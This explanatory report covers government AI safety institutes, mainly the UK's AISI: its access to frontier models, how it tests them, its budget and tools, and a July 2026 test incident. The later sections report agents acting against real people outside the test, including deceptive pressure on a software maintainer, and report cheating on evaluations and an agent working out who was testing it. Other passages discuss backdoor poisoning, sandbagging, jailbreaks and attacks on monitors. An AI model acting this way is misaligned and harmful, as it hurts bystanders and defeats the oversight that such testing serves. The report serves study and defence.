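# Government AI Safety Institutes as a Source of Middle-Power Influence over Frontier AI Labs

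## What is a government AI safety institute, and why would a middle power want one?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed. Most of these countries have no company that makes the models they most want to test. Those models come chiefly from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the leading labs are American or American-owned. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by Google.

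A lab makes the most important decisions about a model under its own country's law and well before the public sees it: what data to train it on, which requests it should refuse, how hard to test it, and when to release it. A foreign government can regulate what the company sells on its territory or decline to buy, but by then the model exists, and refusing it may hurt the country's own firms and hospitals more than it hurts the company. Refusal also doesn't keep the risks out. Coleman and Lawrence point out in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that AI built elsewhere still helps criminals in Britain and leaves British infrastructure open to attack.

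A middle power (a state with real diplomatic and technical weight that is neither the United States nor China) is unlikely to escape this position by building everything itself. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, considers complete independence out of reach while the two countries dominate the field. It looks instead to national strategies that combine some domestic development with influence over technology made elsewhere. A safety institute is one of the cheaper ways to seek that influence. Britain's has £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's own website. Anthropic, a single lab, could soon be worth about $900 billion, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

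### A tester without a regulator's powers

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) describes the British government's plan for the UK institute (AISI), which would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. The department expected early evaluations to cover misuse (such as help with hacking or biological weapons), effects on society, weaknesses in safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of a system.

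The department also said that AISI is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and does not certify any model as safe. It warned that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities. AISI cannot license a model, fine its maker or forbid its release. If its testers find something alarming a week before a launch, they can tell the company and ministers, but the company decides what to do.

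Other institutes follow this pattern to varying degrees. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese bodies as similar technical government institutions, and compares them with less closely related bodies in Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. The EU's AI Office is the main exception because it enforces a law, the EU AI Act, which none of the national institutes does (Centre for Future Generations, *The AI Safety Institute Network*).

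The department first funded a tester that cannot forbid anything because people outside the AI companies knew too little about the most advanced models. In 2023 most evaluations of these models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, told The New York Times. The department gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise to the country from rapid advances in AI, which it can pursue without influencing any company. For example, a government that learns early how much a new model helps a hacker can start repairing its own networks, and AISI works with Britain's security agencies on preparations of this kind. The larger claim that a tester can also change what the labs do needs a separate argument.

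### From a taskforce to a network

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched in April 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023). Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and announced the institute on 26 October (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). It opened on 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading labs agreed to let governments test their models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes in what became the Network. Its first meeting, the subject of CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), took place in San Francisco that November.

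| Body | Start | Names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom (AISI) | April 2023 as a taskforce; November 2023 as an institute | Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce (2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States (CAISI) | November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute (2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (October 2026) |
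| Japan | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | June 2022 as a research centre | Digital Trust Centre (2022); Singapore AI Safety Institute (May 2024) |
| European Union | May 2024 | EU AI Office |
| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Korean AI Safety Institute |
| France | January 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
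| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| The Network | Agreed May 2024; first met November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024); International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The British and American institutes and the Network have all dropped "safety" from their names, mostly because of politics in Washington. The American institute got its newest name a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", an order described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AISI has kept its 2025 name, but in July 2026 the British government broke up the science department that had housed it and announced that responsibility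 for the institute would pass to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

### Access, standing, voice and influence

AI safety institutes can gain access, standing, a voice and influence, which discussions of the institutes often treat as a single achievement. Access is the chance to examine a model. The most prized form is pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Standing is the technical credibility that makes a company take an institute's findings seriously. An institute has a voice when a company or another government consults it before making a decision. It has influence when a company changes what it builds, protects or releases and would not have done so without the institute.

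Suppose a school lets a parent sit in on a maths lesson. She has access, but her visit may change nothing. If she has taught maths herself, the teacher may take her comments seriously, and the head may ask her opinion before ordering new textbooks. She has influence only if the school then orders a different book from the one it would have bought anyway.

AISI's best-known test was of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and security experts widely cited the findings AISI released six days after the announcement. This is good evidence that AISI has access and standing, but it does not show whether Anthropic asked AISI what to do with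 the model or did anything differently because of the answer.

Access comes in degrees. The AI Security Institute's website lists privileged access to companies' development approaches among the benefits of working closely with them. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if labs discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details, but someone who read only the website would probably assume AISI had more access than that.

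Influence is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what a company would have done otherwise. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. There is little reason to doubt him, but a lab that fixes a weakness after AISI points it out might have found it anyway, either before release or soon after. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders often cannot compare what a lab did with what it would have done without AISI.

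### How expertise is supposed to become a voice

An institute can gain influence over a lab by offering tests that the lab cannot easily run itself. Labs are reluctant to hand an unreleased model to outsiders, because doing so risks leaks, delay and embarrassing findings, and they will want something in return. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can carry out evaluations that bear on national security, because those require very sensitive knowledge. Even a company that hires biologists and hackers cannot easily obtain what an intelligence agency knows about how real attackers work. AISI also has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from industry and academic labs, who can follow a lab's engineering. Coleman and Lawrence credit this technical expertise for AISI's place among the handful of organisations that saw Mythos before its release.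 They do not document Anthropic's reasons, but their explanation fits the way AISI's findings were received.

Access then gives a government knowledge that other states lack. A government that tests a model before release learns about a new danger before those that read about it in the news. It can also compare different labs' models. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival labs can tell one another, and the department hoped in 2023 that AISI would serve as a trusted intermediary between them. A tester that has examined several labs' models with the same methods can tell one lab that its safeguards are weaker than its rivals', which the lab would struggle to find out alone.

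Labs and other governments consult people with such knowledge. A lab that has fixed a serious flaw on an institute's advice has a reason to consult it again before the next launch. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia has since set up its own institute. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. A middle power may have an advantage in this advisory role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI can act as an honest broker on highly technical questions because it has the talent and belongs to neither AI superpower.

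If this is right, an institute's advantage should grow with each round of testing, because its staff learn from the work and labs become more likely to invite them back. A country that starts late has to persuade a lab to spend time on a second or third foreign tester when the first already does the job. Britain should therefore have an advantage over the institutes that came after it. But being consulted does not by itself give an institute influence, because a company can hear its advice and still release the model as planned.

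Sceptics reply that this access can be withdrawn. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, and it lost access twice in 2026. In June, US export controls on two Anthropic models cut it off. In September, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. AISI's staff knew as much in September as they had in April, when Anthropic gave them Mythos. Their expertise did not protect them either time, because the objection came from the US government and had nothing to do with the quality of their testing. Relying on the labs for future access also gives AISI a motive to go easy on them.

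Readmission after only 17 days could mean that the tester was valuable, as a defender of the theory would argue, but it could just as easily mean that the White House had made its authority clear and saw no need to press further. Coleman and Lawrence call safety capability Britain's main strategic leverage, but they also conclude from the June episode that even privileged access depends on politics in Washington. They want Britain to keep investing in AISI and also to offer American companies sites and electricity for data centres, on favourable terms, in exchange for guaranteed access to the models, because these would be harder to replace.

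## What does an institute do with an unreleased model, and what can it not see?

A pre-deployment test takes from a few days to several weeks, and much of the work comes before the model arrives. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains the procedure. AISI called it a work in progress, and later publications show that the institute has since made at least one large change, giving models far more computing power during a test.

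### Choosing a model and agreeing terms

AISI looks for models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general-purpose work. It may have to choose models before it can measure their capabilities, so it uses the computing power that went into training as a clue, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. AISI conceded that this could miss other dangerous models. A small model that is very good at biology, for example, might not be chosen for testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025.

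A test shortly before release also assesses a model at only one point in time. AISI would prefer to test during training as well, when a model first outperforms the previous best, and again after release if the developer adds a new tool or outsiders find a way to make the model more capable.

AISI and the company then have to agree on terms that protect both sides' secrets. To guard against leaks, AISI gives each company and each test a code name and restricts what it knows to named staff. AISI wants the company to promise not to log its test questions, because a lab that kept them could train its next model to pass. They also have to agree how much AISI will explain about its results. The company needs enough detail to fix a weakness, but AISI doesn't want to reveal its whole method.

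Timing is also a constraint, because AISI wants time to run the tests, check the results and report back before the launch. It has considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the final model, but in 2024 it did not know how to define "similar enough".

### How much of the model the testers get

With the most basic form of access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, much as a member of the public would. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they learn that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could give those instructions to someone who got round it.

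AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the company plans to release. It also wants to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It asks for regular technical discussions with the company's staff, including the results of the company's own tests. AISI's list doesn't include the training data or the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that anyone would need to run a copy.

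Writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Hurel and her co-authors sort access into three levels. At AL1 (black-box access), a tester can only query the model and read basic documentation. AL2 (grey-box access) adds a partial view of the model's internals and fuller documentation. AL3 (white-box access) gives full access, including to the weights and training data. Their access-and-risk matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model or tampering with it.

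| Form of access | What it lets testers do | Level | Main risks in the matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queries | Measure basic ability and see whether safeguards hold | AL1 | High for bypassing safeguards; medium for theft, since a rival can train a copy on the answers |
| Safeguards off | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse | No separate entry | No separate rating |
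| Visible reasoning | Read the working that a model writes out before it answers | AL2 for the full text | Same rating as ordinary queries |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out abilities that questions alone would miss | AL2 | High for tampering, bypassing safeguards and misuse |
| Internal documents | Compare the company's claims with its own records | AL2 for test results; AL3 for full design records | High for accidental exposure |
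| Weights and internal activity | Inspect the computation behind an answer | AL2 in part; AL3 in full | High for theft and accidental exposure |

Hurel and colleagues take up an argument by Stephen Casper and others that a tester who can see only a model's answers may misjudge why the model gave them. Deeper access helps with this but puts more of the company's property at risk. The matrix gives the highest overall risk to access that lets outsiders change a model's internals, and one of the lowest to ordinary queries. A lab that allows queries but withholds its weights may therefore want to protect its property, not just avoid embarrassment. The institute's own results are sensitive too, because an attacker could use a list of the model's weak points.

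The ratings are rough, and the paper describes its severity levels as indicative. Google supported the work, which considered private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators. AISI fits neither group neatly. Its government security experts can help protect a model, which should lower some of the risks, but a state laboratory that holds several companies' secrets may also be a more attractive target for foreign spies.

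### Building the tasks, running them and scoring them

AISI works out the steps a particular kind of person would take to do harm and what they would need from a model, then builds tests around those steps. If the concern is a novice, the questions must be worded as a novice would word them. When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, testers substitute a harmless one and ask specialists whether success at it would be good evidence about the real one.

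The cheapest tests are large sets of questions, with another AI model marking the answers against a guide written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets tools and works through a long task by itself. Specialists also question models directly, which AISI calls red teaming. In May 2026, The New York Times watched four of them try to get bioweapon instructions out of a chatbot and use a custom algorithm when it refused. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with a model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

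Few launches leave time for all of this, so AISI planned its tests in three tiers:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- If they turn up something worrying, a standard round adds one to two weeks of manual work.
- A large jump in ability can lead to an elevated round of several weeks, with full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study.

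The first tier is the weak point, because if quick tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slower tests that might have found it. AISI listed this as an open scientific question.

To save time, AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions before it receives the model. This preregistration also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming measure afterwards. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it, has to wait until the model arrives. Testers try different prompts and settings, fine-tune the model, get round its safeguards, or build software that gives it tools and repeated attempts. They practise on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would overstate its ability.

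To interpret a model's score, AISI compares it with how people or earlier models do on the same tasks. A model that beats bored volunteers without internet access may still be no help to a professional, so AISI has to decide how expert the volunteers should be, how long they get, and whether to reward them for doing well.

Even then, the pass rate can mislead. AISI has warned that a model may fail because a bug in the test stopped it or because nobody found the right way to prompt it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of models at work and found problems including refusals and faulty tools. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some passes may not show the skill that the task was meant to measure. In one cyber test in 2026, agents went outside the exercise and acted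 against real people and organisations.

### Reporting to the company, ministers and the public

AISI aims to report to the lab while the lab can still change the model or its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security, and it had only begun to set thresholds for results that should trigger action. Without an agreed threshold, the testers can describe what a model did, but the company has to judge whether the danger is acceptable.

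Less is public about what ministers hear. Some of AISI's links to government are personal. Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026 and also security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November AISI published a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI thought at the time that current safety methods had significant limitations and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A minister could not get this judgement about the whole field from any single model's score.

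Publication is the last step. AISI's report on Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, gives enough numbers to show how AISI gets from a test to a public claim.

### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to recover a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the model about five attempts at each of the harder tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the short chunks of text a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures the computing power it uses.) Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

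Each of these challenges tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

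Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section.

The limits AISI stated matter as much as the scores. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

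Ten attempts is also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The result shows that the model can finish the range, but a standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 11% to 60%. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (AISI post, quoted by Shah, 2026, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Completing Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, is better evidence of improvement. By the time of this second report, anyone still relying on the April one was using results from an older version.

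Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* takes up the sceptics' objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on various cyber tests, but its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's results partly support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of its cyber ranges. But the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the tests were wrong, because they measured what a model could do to an undefended network when told to attack it. Real-world harm also depends on who has the model, what its safeguards stop, and how well the targets defend themselves.

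AISI and the US AI Safety Institute signed a partnership in April 2024 and published two joint pre-deployment evaluations later that year, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. At that early stage, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks.

### Why the computing budget changes the answer

If AISI had stopped Mythos Preview at 10 million tokens, the limit it had used for some older models, it would have recorded no complete run of The Last Ones. No model that AISI tested could finish the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to *More compute, more capability*, its July 2026 study of test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while working on a task). The study followed up AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), in which AISI and the testing company Irregular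 found that cyber tests need large token budgets.

An agent uses tokens to plan, try things, read the results and correct its mistakes, and longer tasks need more of each. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only when allowed 10 million tokens or more.

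AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a token budget of 2.5 million to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A government that kept using the smaller token budget would therefore underestimate both what the models can do and how fast they are improving.

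The technical paper behind the study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues' *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), compares up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. More computing power did not help on all of them. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Models in the cyber tests were told when they had succeeded, which makes it easier to know when to keep trying. That seems fair for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it would be more help than a model could expect in many other tasks.

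These findings give a reason to worry about short access windows. AISI varied the number of tokens, not the number of days, so it has not directly measured the effect of a short window, but large token budgets take time to use. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, which works well on some question sets. McFadyen and colleagues found that this helps least on tasks where each step changes the system the model is working on, as in a simulated break-in. Such tasks need one long, unbroken attempt, and testers then need more days to study the model's failures and try again with better tools. If they have only a week, a low score may mean that they ran out of time. A high score is easier to trust if they have ruled out cheating, because the model did the task.

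Budgets also limit the tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlights AISI's warning that the most informative evaluations may be expensive.

### What stays hidden

Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares AISI's work to crash-testing a car. Unlike a crash laboratory, which can take the car apart afterwards to see how the factory built it, AISI's researchers cannot see how labs train the top models.

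Without the training data, testers cannot easily tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. They may also miss behaviour that someone planted. In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, may be easier than researchers had believed. A poisoned model could behave normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would be unlikely to find it by questioning the model.

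The rules a company trains its model to follow are hard to see for the same reason. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about vaccines. The company may have intended the refusal, or training may have produced it by accident, and it looks the same either way. Comparing the released version with a helpful-only one shows roughly what the safeguards block, but not which behaviour the company rewarded or what it told the model to do when two rules conflict. A company can publish its principles, but outsiders need the training records to check how it applied them.

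Testers also cannot be sure that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent confined to a test environment worked out which organisation was running it and reconstructed part of AISI's research history, despite measures meant to prevent this. A model that recognises a test could in principle hide an ability or act more carefully than usual. AISI has studied ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, and fuller access to a model's reasoning and internal activity would give it more evidence to examine.

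The largest gap may be companies' own use of a model before they offer it to anyone else. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and expect labs to use the most advanced future systems internally first. A test before public release can still come after months of such use. If the model helps write the company's software or build its successor, some of the risk arises before an outside tester sees it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes internal deployment as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI, and links recent hacks by escaped OpenAI agents partly to an unreleased model.

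The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes a similar complaint on behalf of the US government. It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026 without facing export controls, and wants companies to disclose any system at least as capable as their own best, whatever its stage of development. The think tank has a political agenda, but the gap it describes would be wider for a foreign tester, which has no authority over the company.

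AISI has a partial view of what happens inside the labs. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to catch misbehaviour by their own models. These attacks can show whether a monitor misses misbehaviour, but testers still depend on the company to tell them which models it is running and what it is using them for.

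## What do money, computing power and expert staff buy an institute?

Testing of this kind requires people who can design the tests, computers to run them on and money for both. In June 2023, Britain's science department employed one AI researcher, according to a progress report by AISI (2024). By the time of that report, in May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has more than 100. AISI publishes the current number on its website, along with figures for its funding and computing. The annual accounts of DSIT (2026), the science department that housed AISI until this year, provide a partial check on these figures.

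| Resource | AISI's website, June 2026 | DSIT's accounts, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | £240 million over the four years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year on average |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Public computing | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of it | £1 billion to expand the national AI Research Resource twentyfold, not reserved for AISI |

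The two budget figures don't necessarily conflict, since the website may show an earlier year's budget. The safer figure for the years ahead is £60 million. The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, which must cover several years and probably includes money from before the current settlement.

The £1.5 billion computing figure is the value of public supercomputing that AISI can use ahead of other researchers, so AISI can't spend it on salaries. It can run a model such as Mythos on those machines only if the lab hands over the weights. It doesn't need any lab's permission to use them for its own research or to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap gives a government a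 rough idea of how long it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with an ability it saw in a restricted one.

### What the staff bring

The New York Times reported that AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year. That is well above the usual civil service scales for non-senior officials, but AI companies have offered some of the same people millions of dollars. AISI's whole budget would hire about 40 of them at $2 million each. So AISI also depends on people who will take a large pay cut for a few years of public service. The chance to study several labs' unreleased models presumably helps attract them. If so, losing access would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

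Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from the labs. According to its website, Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Their experience matters most when a lab disputes a result. For example, AISI might report that a model can plan a break-in, and the lab might reply that the test gave the model a hint. Someone who has built such tests at a lab can judge whether the objection is serious and design an experiment to settle it. An official without that background would have to accept the objection on trust or ignore it.

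Skilled staff also find flaws that the labs have missed. In 2026, AISI's red team took about six hours to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking tips. In February that year, AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote that developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. As AISI's director, he would be expected to say this. OpenAI's statement that working with the British and American institutes strengthened its products' safeguards is better evidence, although OpenAI also benefits from looking cooperative.

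The value of secret knowledge is harder to judge. AISI works closely with the defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps defend British networks, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A weapons specialist might know, for example, which kinds of help would make a real difference to an attacker and which are already in any textbook. But because this knowledge is secret, outsiders cannot check how much questions written with it improve on the lab's own.

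### How the cost of a test grows

Computing time on closed models is a running cost, whether AISI or the lab pays for it. A test's maximum cost is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the token limit per attempt and the price per token. The calculations below assume $10 per million tokens, but real prices vary between models, and providers often charge less for text that an agent rereads.

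| Test of one model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Maximum cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short cyber tasks, low limit | 100 | 5 | 2.5 million | 1.25 billion | $12,500 |
| Short cyber tasks, high limit | 100 | 5 | 50 million | 25 billion | $250,000 |
| One cyber range | 1 | 10 | 100 million | 1 billion | $10,000 |
| Tasks that take a person a week | 50 | 10 | 1 billion | 500 billion | $5 million |

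The cyber range matches AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, and AISI has used both of the limits for short tasks. The numbers of short and week-long tasks are made up for the example. Doubling either the number of attempts or the token limit doubles the bill, so doubling both quadruples it.

Running the week-long tasks on seven models would cost up to $35 million, over two-fifths of AISI's yearly budget. The cost could be lower because attempts that succeed early use fewer tokens, and AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

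Money doesn't solve the whole problem, because models become too good at the existing tasks for the tests to measure their abilities. Without a token cap, models would succeed so often on AISI's current cyber tasks that it could no longer calculate their time horizons reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI then needs longer tasks, which take more expert time to write and more tokens to run. According to the same article, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the length of software task AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the longest tasks AI can complete become about seven times longer in a year. AISI's budget is not growing nearly that fast, so it will rely on falling token prices or test more selectively.

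### Standing through shared tools

AISI has also earned standing by giving away software. Inspect, released in spring 2024, lets researchers set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the answers and keep a detailed record of what each model did. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 tests. If two institutes run the same test in Inspect and get different results, they can compare the records to look for the reason. If they each used their own software, they might spend weeks working out whether the models or the software caused the difference.

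Inspect only covers the test itself. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the machinery around a test, with links to the code where AISI has made it public. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate covers building tests that others can repeat and compare.
- Isolate covers running agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with containment that fits the risk.
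- Connect covers the link to the companies that supply models, including records of use and control of costs.
- Run covers the computers, data and software that researchers work with every day.
- Scale covers running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

AISI suggests that an organisation could use all five as a plan for "building their own AISI".

The best evidence that people use Inspect comes from two evaluators. A member of METR's technical staff called it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and said that METR had built its own platform on top of it. Apollo Research, a British testing firm, tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its in-house system and now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. AISI chose these endorsements for its own announcement, but replacing a working system takes a lot of work, so Apollo probably switched because it found Inspect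 useful. More than 240 people have also contributed to the main code.

There is less evidence that governments use Inspect. AISI's announcement mentions other government institutions without naming them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count several national safety institutes among the users, including in the United States. AISI has also said that companies use its tools, but the announcement names no frontier lab. Even if every lab adopted Inspect, AISI would not gain access to the labs, because they can download it without showing AISI anything. AISI does gain a say in how other people measure models, and a supply of researchers who already know its methods. Inspect also helps institutes that may one day compete with AISI for the labs' attention.

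### The incident of July and August 2026

On 28 July 2026, less than six weeks after AISI published the Playbook, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, describes the evaluation, in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges across 122 runs. As was standard in its cyber tests, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

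Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

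The bad behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public site that later agents found and used. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Some agents had faulty instructions implying that the task could be solved only by going outside its limits, but others broke the limits with correct instructions. The instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or misusing the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a rule. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and general security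 monitoring flagged the behaviour three days after it began.

Within an hour of that alarm, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three promised changes with help from the NCSC: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and test environments. Most evaluation work could then resume, though AISI called this only the first phase.

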